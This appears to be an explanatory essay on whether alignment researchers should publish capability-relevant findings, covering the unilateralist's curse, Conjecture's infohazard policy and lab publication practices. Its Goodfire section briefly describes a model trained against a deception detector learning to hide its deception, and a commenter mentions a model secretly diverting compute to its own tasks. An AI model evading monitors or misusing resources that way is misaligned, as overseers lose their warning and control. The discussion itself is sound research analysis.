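Leake (2024), co-founder and head of research at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, argued in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that researchers should share their ideas only in private with trusted alignment researchers, or keep them to themselves if they have nobody to share with. Leake claimed that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is easier than building an aligned one, and that more people with more money are attempting the easier task. Leake also thought it hard to know which ideas will make things better. Leake accepted that keeping ideas private would make alignment harder to solve, but did not think it would make it impossible.

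Leake was somewhat more moderate in the comments, explaining that the post was partly meant to make people weigh the decision at all. Leake thought some research tends to be good to publish, especially work on what goals an AI should have. Leake did not include interpretability, which the post had used as an example of what people should stop sharing.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how well authors can recognise a harmful result. Suppose that 95 results in every 100 would each do 1 unit of good if published, while the other 5 would each do 30 units of harm. Publishing everything comes to 95 − 150 = −55, so silence, at 0, is better. Now suppose authors decide for themselves. They wrongly withhold 10% of the harmless results, and they catch a share *d* of the harmful ones. The total is

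85.5 − 150 × (1 − *d*),

which is above zero only if *d* is more than 43%. If each harmful result did 10 units of harm instead of 30, publishing everything would come to +45. Individual judgement would then have to beat open publication instead of silence, and authors would need to catch only 19% of the harmful results. Nobody seems to have measured *d* for interpretability, and since authors get so little feedback, they can hardly measure it for themselves.

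Most of the commenters disagreed with Leake. One replied that it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and also hard to persuade anyone to use it. The commenter argued that there are too many ideas around, so people ignore those without strong evidence, and that knowing which ideas are correct is what's valuable. This is reassuring about speculation on a forum, but less so about a finding like the junior employee's, which would come with evidence.

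Another commenter argued that there seem to be more than ten people working on capabilities for each one working on safety. If both groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this made them half as productive, safety research would slow down by 50%. Someone objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped turn text predictors into widely useful products. The commenter doubted both the example and the general claim. However, the calculation relies on averages, and Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few results to have most of the impact, so a single unusual result could make it wrong.

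A third commenter agreed that people should stop publishing current alignment research, and perhaps stop doing it, if it did nothing for alignment. But this commenter thought the research did help, and suspected that this was the main point of disagreement.

Leake also argued that even a very small harmful contribution is worth avoiding. Two of Hobbhahn and Chan's commenters, who disagreed about much else, both thought that almost no individual substantially affects capabilities but that publishing norms could. One guessed that norms might change the speed of progress by around 10%. If that is right, an author can be correct that her own paper hardly matters, even though many authors who reason the same way have a large combined effect.

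## What happens when many people judge alone

When several groups have the same finding, any one of them can make it public. Suppose the university group and three others have caught up with the junior employee's company, so five groups now have her unpublished finding. Each weighs the consequences in good faith and publishes if it expects more good than harm. If publication would be harmful, one group's mistake is enough to release the finding, even when the other four judge correctly.

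Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for everyone, and that person's estimate of the action's value tends to be too high. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

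Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid probably comes from someone who overestimated it, so the winner tends to pay too much. Unlike the winning bidder, who bears the loss, a group that publishes a harmful finding imposes it on everyone.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of *N* groups has the same chance *p* of mistaking a harmful paper for a good one, and their mistakes are independent. A group correctly holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The harmful paper therefore appears with probability

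1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Unless *p* is zero, this gets closer and closer to 1 as the number of groups grows.

To find *p*, Bostrom and colleagues give publication a true value, which is negative if the paper does more harm than good. Each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the groups have no general bias for or against publishing. Suppose a harmful paper has a value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. A group will publish this paper if its error is greater than +1, which makes its estimate positive. That happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, a group wrongly holds back a good paper with a value of +1 equally often.

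The harmful paper has a 16% chance of appearing with one group, 29% with two, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. With five groups the chance is 58%, but they could agree on a different rule. The last column of the table gives the average value per paper if good and harmful papers are equally common. A perfect judge would score 0.50, and publishing everything or nothing would score 0.

| Rule for the five groups | Harmful paper (−1) appears | Good paper (+1) appears | Average value per paper |
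|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| One named group decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| At least three must agree (majority) | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| At least four must agree | 0.3% | 82% | 0.41 |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% | 0.21 |

Under majority rule, a harmful paper is published only if at least three of the five groups make the same mistake. If each group makes it with probability *p*, the chance of this is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵, or 3.1%. Letting any group publish does worse than picking one group at random and letting it decide, even though the five groups together know more than one does.

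The curse would be less of a problem for very harmful papers if people could estimate their value as precisely as that of mildly harmful ones. If the value were −3, the chance that any of the five groups published would then be only 0.7%, because a group would have to make an error three times as large. But if their errors also grew threefold, the chance would be 58% again.

### The veto rule

A veto rule would let any group that sees a danger stop the others, so a paper would appear only if all five agreed. A harmful paper would get through only if all five were wrong, which happens about once in 10,000 times. But one group's mistake would be enough to block a good paper, which happens 58% of the time, exactly as often as a harmful paper appears when anyone may publish. The veto rule gives the decision to the most pessimistic group instead of the most optimistic. With ten groups, only 18%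 of good papers would appear.

Bostrom and colleagues think the same curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block a resolution. The other is from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld would have released the god Baldr if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

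The junior employee's own team can make both errors, since any of the four authors can block the joint paper or post its idea. If each acts on her own judgement, with the same error rates, they would release a good joint paper about half the time, and the idea behind a harmful one would get out just as often.

A veto could still be worthwhile if a harmful paper did far more damage than a good one did good. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) prove that the best voting rule stays the same or gets stricter as wrong approvals become more harmful. We can use the table to work out how harmful they would have to be. Requiring four votes instead of three makes a difference only when exactly three groups are in favour. This split is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 5.3, times as likely with a good paper as with a harmful one. The stricter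 rule is therefore better only if the total at stake with harmful papers is more than 5.3 times the total with good ones. Going from four votes to five requires a ratio of more than 5.3³, or about 149.

In the earlier example that tested the case for silence, the ratio was only 150/95, or about 1.6, so a simple majority would still be the best rule. A veto would be justified only if the stakes were much more lopsided than this or the groups were much worse at recognising harmful papers.

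### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good who could publish or block alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group is no longer expected to publish too much or too little. They describe three ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is to deliberate. If the five groups shared their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A harmful paper would then appear 1.3% of the time and a good one 98.7% of the time. Averaging is better than a majority vote because it uses each estimate's distance from zero, while a vote counts only whether the estimate is above or below zero. However, people who share all their evidence may still disagree, and they may not know who else to talk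 to. If the finding is an information hazard, telling someone about it may be the disclosure in dispute. The five groups already have the finding, but they can't discuss it until at least one of them admits to having it.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A group's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, so the group should ask what the paper is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest of the five. Careful bidders lower their bids for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero an estimate should be before a group acts on it, in a case where the true values also follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They get 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four, and the same equation gives about 1.13 for five. If all five groups used this threshold, the harmful paper in the table would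 appear 8% of the time and the good one 95% of the time, which is a large improvement. But the groups would need to know how many of them there were and how large their errors tended to be, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such a calculation.

The remaining approach is to defer in action but not in belief, or as they put it, "comply in action, defy in thought." A group can go on believing that the paper is good while letting a rule decide whether to release it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, since it amounts to having one named decider. It gives no protection against that person's mistakes, though, and few people would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more practical rules:

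- Follow existing laws and customs that restrain people from acting alone. This may only move the problem up a level, because if each country makes its own law, the most permissive country decides for everyone.
- Hold a majority vote and abide by the result. They leave open who should have a vote.
- If a vote is impossible, publish only if you think a majority would have voted for it. This works to the extent that people can predict one another's views. A group that assumes everyone agrees with it will behave just as it did before.

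### If everyone reasons it through

In the basic model, each group publishes whenever its own estimate is positive. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational people wouldn't do that. It draws on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 theory of jury voting.

Suppose 15 people have the same result, and publishing it is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each privately judges which it is and is right 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful result is as bad as withholding a good one. If all 15 acted on their own judgment, at least one would publish a harmful result 99% of the time and a good one almost always, so the group would make the wrong decision about half the time.

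A person with a favourable impression who knows that the others are following theirs should stay silent. Her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which would mean that all of them had unfavourable impressions. Each impression changes the odds by a factor of three, so one favourable and 14 unfavourable ones make it about 1.6 million to one (3¹³) that the paper is harmful. But the others can reason in the same way, and if they are all going to stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing from their silence. Her own impression is then a good reason to publish.

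An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. The post finds one in which people with unfavourable impressions stay silent and people with favourable ones publish only some of the time, with a probability *s*. For this to be an equilibrium, someone with a favourable impression must have no reason to prefer either choice. So if the other 14 stay silent, the paper must be equally likely to be good or harmful:

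0.75 × (1 − 0.75*s*)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25*s*)^14.

If the paper is good, each of the others has a 75% chance of forming a favourable impression and so publishes with probability 0.75*s*. If it is harmful, each publishes with probability 0.25*s*. Solving the equation gives *s* = 0.145, so each person with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time.

A harmful paper then appears with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25*s*)^15, or 43%, and a good one fails to appear with probability (1 − 0.75*s*)^15, or 18%. Overall, the group is wrong about 30% of the time, which is much better than half the time but worse than one person deciding alone (25%) or a majority vote (2%). At equilibrium, adding more people raises the error rate slightly, to a limit of about 31%.

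One reader of *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* thought the post proved Bostrom and colleagues' point instead of rebutting it, since correcting for the curse is one of their own remedies. The post accepts their formal result and objects only that people often fail to mention that it applies to those who act directly on their own judgement. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) had already pointed out that people with a 75% reliable signal may do best to act on it only some of the time. They cite an addendum by Armstrong (2012), *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, which proves that if identical agents with the same goal all use the best shared strategy, none can do better by departing from it alone.

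The group can do better, though, if its members can tell one another apart. Suppose everyone expects only the tallest person to publish, and that person stays silent. Anyone else with a favourable impression can infer that the tallest person had an unfavourable one. The two impressions cancel out, so nobody else has a reason to break the rule and publish. Rational people could therefore follow a rule that names one decider, and be wrong 25% of the time instead of 30%, if they had a way to agree on it in advance.

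### How people behave

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how far people make this correction. Their eight experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, any one participant could impose an event on everyone. The participants shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

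Participants imposed events too often, as Bostrom and colleagues predicted, because they often acted when their own information made an event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes did not impose an event that looked worthwhile. The tendency to impose too often was usually stronger. Fear of responsibility partly offset it when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

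The fifth experiment was a game with two boxes, one of which contained a prize of $0.01 or $1. Each player received a private hint that pointed to box A or box B and was between 51% and 100% reliable. The whole group got box B if at least one player chose it, and box A otherwise. A player therefore had to decide how reliable a hint for B should be before acting on it. In equilibrium, this threshold is about 74% for a group of three, 82% for five and nearly 97% for fifty.

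Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, simulated this game with thresholds fitted to the players' behaviour. For the smaller prize, the average threshold was about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of fifty. The larger prize raised the threshold by about 4 percentage points. If these estimates are right, people in small groups were about as cautious as they should have been, or slightly too cautious, and hardly adjusted when the group was larger. A group of fifty with a threshold of 77% would choose box B about 93% of the time when the prize was in A, compared with about 6% at the equilibrium threshold. The fitted thresholds are Baldava's approximations, not results reported by Lewis and colleagues.

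A high threshold works much better in this game than randomising did for the 15 people with 75% reliable impressions, because a few of the fifty players will usually have a nearly conclusive hint, and only they act. An interpretability researcher is unlikely to have evidence that reliable.

Evidence from auctions also suggests that people don't fully correct for what others know. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with the results of a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. Buyers bid for an item whose value only the seller knew, so a seller's acceptance was a sign that the item was worth less. Fully rational buyers would have bid about 3.00, but the average bid was 3.78. In a version without this problem, bids averaged 2.03, very close to the predicted 2.00, so the buyers weren't just generous. In another version, a rational buyer would have bid more after taking the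 seller's acceptance into account, but bids averaged 0.74 instead of the predicted 1.00.

Experienced people may do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* mentions a study of US federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. But a firm that overpays learns this from its accounts and has a reason to bid less next time. Authors seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory buyers are probably a better guide to their behaviour.

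### Shared errors, other goals and unknown groups

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists the conditions under which the curse arises. Several people must share a goal, each must be able to affect it by acting alone, all must be fallible, and each must decide independently. The five groups are fallible and each can publish alone, but it is less certain that they share a goal or decide independently.

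The groups' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because interpretability researchers read the same papers and forum posts. Suppose half the variance in each group's error comes from something they all share, such as a mistaken belief about what engineers find useful. If any group may publish, the harmful paper in the table then appears 41% of the time instead of 58%. Under majority rule it appears 11% of the time instead of 3%, and adding more groups to the vote would not bring this below about 8%. Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make voting less useful as a remedy. The chance with one named decider stays at 16%, so voting improves on a single decider by much less than it does in the table.

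Nobody seems to have measured these correlations among interpretability researchers. Li and Hai measured them among 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes on whether to approve claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. On their scale, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, pairs of openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6, and repeated answers from the same model were close to 1. If the five groups all asked the same chatbot whether to publish, they might get little more than one independent opinion.

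Li and Hai also found that choosing a voting rule based on how serious each of the two mistakes is mattered more than allowing for shared errors. The choice of rule reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and allowing for shared errors reduced it by a further 3 percentage points. Their tasks had known answers, whereas the five groups would have to guess how often they are wrong.

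A more serious problem is that the parties may not share the same goals. If the university group wants to publish because it values openness for its own sake, it may agree with the company about every consequence and still disagree about what to do. Averaging their estimates won't settle that disagreement. If the company wants to keep the finding secret for profit, its vote isn't evidence that publication would be harmful. A majority vote can still settle a conflict of interests, but the argument that it is likely to find the right answer no longer applies.

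The groups also need some idea of how many others have the finding, and in the original example the junior employee doesn't know that the university group exists. Even a guess that is too low helps. If each of the five groups thought there was only one other and used the threshold of 0.54, the harmful paper would appear 27% of the time, less than half as often as with no correction. But a guess that is too high can keep good papers from being published. A group that was alone but used the threshold for five would publish only 45% of them.

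### Mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many things people now regard as progress began with someone who acted against the wishes of almost everyone else, which is awkward for their principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version, which calls such implications embarrassing, also discusses Galileo, who under the principle arguably should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

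*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* extends the objection with other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding, and that a general principle of conformity would hold back progress even more. It also argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons, the dangers are already widely understood, so opponents of an action should argue about the specific harm.

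Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who failed. They also suggest that acting alone may really have done more good than harm, but only because people used to be far too deferential and the curse counteracted this. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Luck could explain even a large number of successes if they all depended on science turning out to be beneficial, because one lucky outcome would then account for them all.

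If humanity was lucky, people should still correct for the curse, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, correcting for it could make things worse for as long as that deference lasts. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first. Interpretability is a mixed case, because researchers can gain from caution as well as from publishing. If all five groups already underestimated the value of publishing by half a unit, that alone would have about the same effect as the right correction for two groups. If they also used the full threshold for five, the chance that a good paper appeared would fall from 95% to 78%.

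Many of the famous mavericks don't fit the model well. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that Galileo and the Church didn't share the same values, and that many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Tubman and the slaveholders were not making independent estimates of the common good. These cases are therefore weak evidence on whether people who do share a goal should correct for the curse, but they are a good reason to check that others share the goal before deferring to them. If the junior employee found that a product was dangerous, and everyone else who knew owned company shares, a vote among them would be a poor guide to what she should do.

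Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the wider public, many of whom might have supported him. With an information hazard, however, outsiders can't judge a finding they haven't seen. The 2013 version suggests imagining how they would vote if they knew, though someone determined to publish could easily imagine that they would agree with her. It also warns that the principle could help already powerful groups act together, for example by prolonging a mafia cartel that no boss will leave without the others. AI companies that deferred to one another about publication could likewise end up keeping embarrassing findings from everyone else.

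Another commenter suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Agreement among people who usually disagree is strong evidence, but only if they felt free to disagree. The five groups would therefore do better to write down their estimates before they discuss the finding, since discussion could give them shared errors that a vote wouldn't remove.

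## When the organisation decides

A company can write rules into its employees' contracts, whereas the five groups have no way to make one another follow a rule. Naming one person to decide removes the unilateralist's curse among the company's own researchers, but not between the company and outside groups.

A company can also notice risks that its individual researchers can't. Suppose another team at the junior employee's company has found a way to run the mechanism she studied with less compute. Each finding may look fairly harmless to the people who made it, but a manager who knows about both may see that together they would make a stronger model. The company can also pay for better security than a lone researcher could afford. If a release turns out badly, the company is accountable and could lose money and its reputation.

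All of this helps an organisation carry out a decision. Whether it decides well depends on its procedures and on what it wants.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, an alignment company that started work in March 2022, published its secrecy rules that July in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, partly so that outsiders could shame it if it broke them. It also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, because two organisations can talk more freely if each knows how the other handles secrets.

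Conjecture was sure that some of its alignment research would turn up ways to make AI more powerful. Its policy restricted only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. This included information such as code, techniques and theories that would help people train networks faster. Staff were also not to reveal that Conjecture was using a published technique for faster training, or was even interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique. The policy explicitly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company.

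The policy had three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or another alignment organisation | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
| Public | Anyone | |

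Suppose the junior employee had worked under these rules. When her project began, the project lead would have met Connor Leahy, the chief executive and "infohazard coordinator", to discuss what the project covered, what already existed in writing, who knew about it and who needed to know. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret, so hers almost certainly would have. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the case was too complicated to accept at once.

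The team would then have written an access list with the four authors and Leahy on it. If she wanted to show the finding to a colleague on the safety team, she would have had to ask the project lead and then give everyone on the list a chance to object. Leahy would have settled any objection and could have refused the request even if everyone else had agreed. The members could have agreed in writing that certain facts were safe to share more widely. Otherwise, she could have said only that she was working on a secret project.

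Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects and code repositories rather than individual ideas, which are hard to track. It accepted that this would keep more information secret than necessary. It was considering well-known alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano for the outside vote on publication, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

Conjecture asked staff and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it would immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior managers. It promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and he would have to explain his reasons to everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, the next person in line would decide, possibly with outside help.

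### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture, which started with about eight people and was growing, kept secrets from its own staff because "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. If only five people know the secrets, and each has a 95% chance of keeping them, the chance that all of them do is 77%.

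This is the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, with a leak in place of a mistaken decision to publish. It assumes that leaks are independent and that people are as careful with a secret that 30 colleagues know as with one that five know. It also leaves out time, although Conjecture noted elsewhere in the policy that long-term secrets are harder to keep. If each person's 99% chance of keeping the secret covered a single year, 30 people would have about a 5% chance of keeping it for ten.

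The chance that any one person leaks also depends on their circumstances. Most of Conjecture's staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues and talked a lot about work. The company expected isolated or stressed people to be more likely to leak. It considered letting people on secret projects also work on an open one, and two staff members volunteered to listen to anyone struggling with the secrecy.

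### Objections, and what happened next

Commenters mostly welcomed the policy but expected it to be slow. One disliked the need for consensus and thought a single person should make each decision, perhaps with a way for a group of colleagues to block it. The same commenter warned that consulting outsiders could make a decision take months instead of days, and suggested recruiting them in advance and having them promise to vote within, say, a month.

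The coordinator could also cause delays. If Leahy was busy, a team might wait weeks to show its work to someone who could have helped, and nobody would see what had been lost by waiting. The commenter proposed deadlines for him. He would answer the same day if someone wanted to share a private project with a particular person, within two days if a team wanted to add a collaborator to a secret project, and within five working days if anyone wanted to change a project's level. The commenter also thought Leahy would find it hard to plan well if nobody else knew all the secrets, and recommended that two people know them all.

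Another commenter pointed out that because every member of the project had to agree to release a secret, it would be harder to release the more people knew it. A secret known to 20 people would be likely to leak but difficult to release properly, while two people and the coordinator could release a much more dangerous one quite easily. The commenter wanted a rule that depended less on group size.

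The policy also gives voters very little guidance beyond the five examples of hazardous information. It doesn't define how much capability gain is too much, or how to weigh that gain against a benefit to alignment. Voters have to work this out for themselves, so the quality of the decision depends on their judgement.

In a retrospective that November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that Conjecture's policy was binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but none had publicly committed to anything similar, and as far as the company knew only one had done so privately. Conjecture also decided to publish faster. It had spent too long polishing its work, partly to impress funders, and had learned from other interpretability researchers that many useful small experiments were never published. It would still keep hazardous findings secret. The policy was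 still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, though this doesn't show that staff still follow it.

Conjecture also announced a product arm in the retrospective, because donations would not pay for the alignment research it wanted to do. This makes the policy harder to interpret, since every example on its list of hazardous information is also something a company selling AI products would hide from competitors.

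### Practice at the largest companies

Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that by January 2026, AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared. Some of the most detailed accounts of how companies decide what to publish come from current and former staff, often speaking anonymously. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collected several of these accounts, and its author warned that they were neither thorough nor balanced.

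A prominent researcher at Anthropic told the author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The author's impression was that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits against the risk of misuse and the commercial cost, and leaned towards publishing. In 2025 a lead researcher there described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things", though teams still considered whether a result was useful enough to justify writing it up. On this later account, researchers make most of the decision, and the main obstacle is time.

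People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it published most of its research on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Both may be right, because French-Owen also counted practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm, which he thought took up most of the effort. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had not felt pressure himself but thought he might be unusually good at ignoring it.

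A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. Safety can be a good reason for this, since attackers might exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. But a paper like this is also bad publicity, and holding it back could delay warnings that outside researchers need to help.

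In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers now had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarised two of the researchers' complaints, that the company had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

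Another summary, El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, gives more detail on these cases. One paper suggested that Google's Gemini was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The other described security flaws in ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly feared that OpenAI would see it as an attack. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company did not block security research but followed responsible disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone announces it. That is a good reason to delay the ChatGPT paper, but it doesn't explain the decision on the Gemini paper, if the researchers described that paper accurately.

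DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. ITdaily traced the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google laboratory, after which product development took priority. In August, current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the company's focus on Gemini was one of several reasons for a run of departures, along with large offers from competitors and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers felt that Gemini was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them to DeepMind.

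### Goodfire and intentional design

Publishing, like secrecy, can suit a company's business. Goodfire sells interpretability and publishes a good deal of its research. In February 2026 it announced "intentional design", a programme to use interpretability in training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains that developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants instead to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose what the model keeps.

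Goodfire gives the example of a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. Training calculates how each example should change the model. Goodfire compares this change with patterns that a sparse autoencoder has separated out of the model's internal activity, each labelled in ordinary language. The comparison shows that the text would strengthen arithmetic, pirate speech and several irrelevant habits, such as starting sentences with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the rest.

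Deleting the pirate part of the change fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, though the essay doesn't explain how they work. In the longer term, Goodfire imagines using a second language model, guided by a written set of principles, to determine what the first should learn from every example.

Goodfire expects the same method to let developers align a model while it is still learning and to let models learn from far fewer examples by using detailed feedback in words. Learning from fewer examples would be a capability gain, so Goodfire can't publish the method to help with alignment without also sharing that gain.

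Critics worry instead about what happens when developers penalise a model each time a detector finds it planning to deceive its users. The model may stop planning to deceive, or it may keep doing so in a way the detector misses. The second outcome is worse than having no penalty, since the developers have lost their warning and may think they have solved the problem. Choosing between labelled parts of a change doesn't obviously avoid this. Unless the researchers can identify every part correctly, the unwanted lesson may remain in a part they don't understand.

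Goodfire accepts that crude versions of its approach have this fault. One safeguard is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model, as in *Features as Rewards*. Goodfire reports that this held up over billions of tokens of training and that the detector could still recognise false claims in the trained model. Another is to keep separate tools for training and testing. The training tools would have to use little compute because they run constantly, while developers could use much more for thorough tests before release. But Goodfire admits that the most successful current tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that had learned to evade one might evade others. Goodfire describes all of these solutions as hypothetical and would want extensive tests before anyone used them on a leading model.

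People have defended the general idea by pointing to human compassion. Someone can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs as well as to what the person sees. Compassion usually lasts a lifetime despite this. The comparison suggests that a reward can depend on a mind's internal states without teaching the mind to disguise them, but it doesn't show that Goodfire has found a way to do this. Goodfire's own, more practical argument is that judging the approach too early could rule out useful solutions, and that alignment methods need to keep up because other companies seem to be racing towards superintelligence. It says it isn't trying to build superintelligence itself.

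The safeguards depend on whoever does the training. Goodfire can keep its testing tools out of its own training runs, but once it has published both its training and testing tools, a less careful company can train against all of them. Goodfire had more control over Ember, an earlier product that gave customers access to a model's internal features. It removed features associated with harmful content, filtered user inputs and model outputs, and let safety researchers apply to study the removed features. It could do this because customers had to go through its service, whereas anyone can use a published method without permission.

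Goodfire received comments on the essay from outside researchers, including Nanda and Potts. Any of them could have warned it about a serious mistake, but Goodfire decided whether to publish. It also had a commercial reason to publish, since it announced a new round of investment on 5 February and its business depends on convincing people that interpretability is useful. A company that sells models, by contrast, may profit by hiding how it improves them.

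### Telling safety from profit

When a company withholds a finding, outsiders often can't tell whether it is protecting the public or its profits. Withholding a dangerous finding protects the public equally well whatever the motive. But the motive affects what the company will do with its next finding, which may be safe to publish but more profitable to keep secret.

*On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a company withholds important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It might also hide a safety method that would be too expensive to use, to avoid critics asking why it wasn't using the method. The post's author thought that ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explained most unpublished safety work.

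A commenter doubted that customers would reward a company for reducing the risk of extinction, since everyone shares that risk whichever company they buy from. Customers do pay for a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes. If the commenter is right, companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold research that makes models more reliable. The author replied that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs its owner money and may also be an early sign of something much worse.

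There is better evidence of hoarding in the self-driving car industry. The post describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people about why companies in that industry rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". Crash data is not much like a finding about a neural network, but the incentive to withhold it is much the same.

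A company's restraint in promoting or publishing its work is weak evidence of its motives. After GPT-4's release in 2023, the forum post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praised DeepMind for having promoted its achievements less in recent years. Its author guessed that DeepMind was deliberately trying not to make powerful AI look exciting, and that this probably hurt its position in the AI race. Two years later, some DeepMind researchers attributed the company's new restrictions on publication to competition. Promotion differs from publication, and the company's motives may have changed in between, but restraint looks much the same from outside in both cases.

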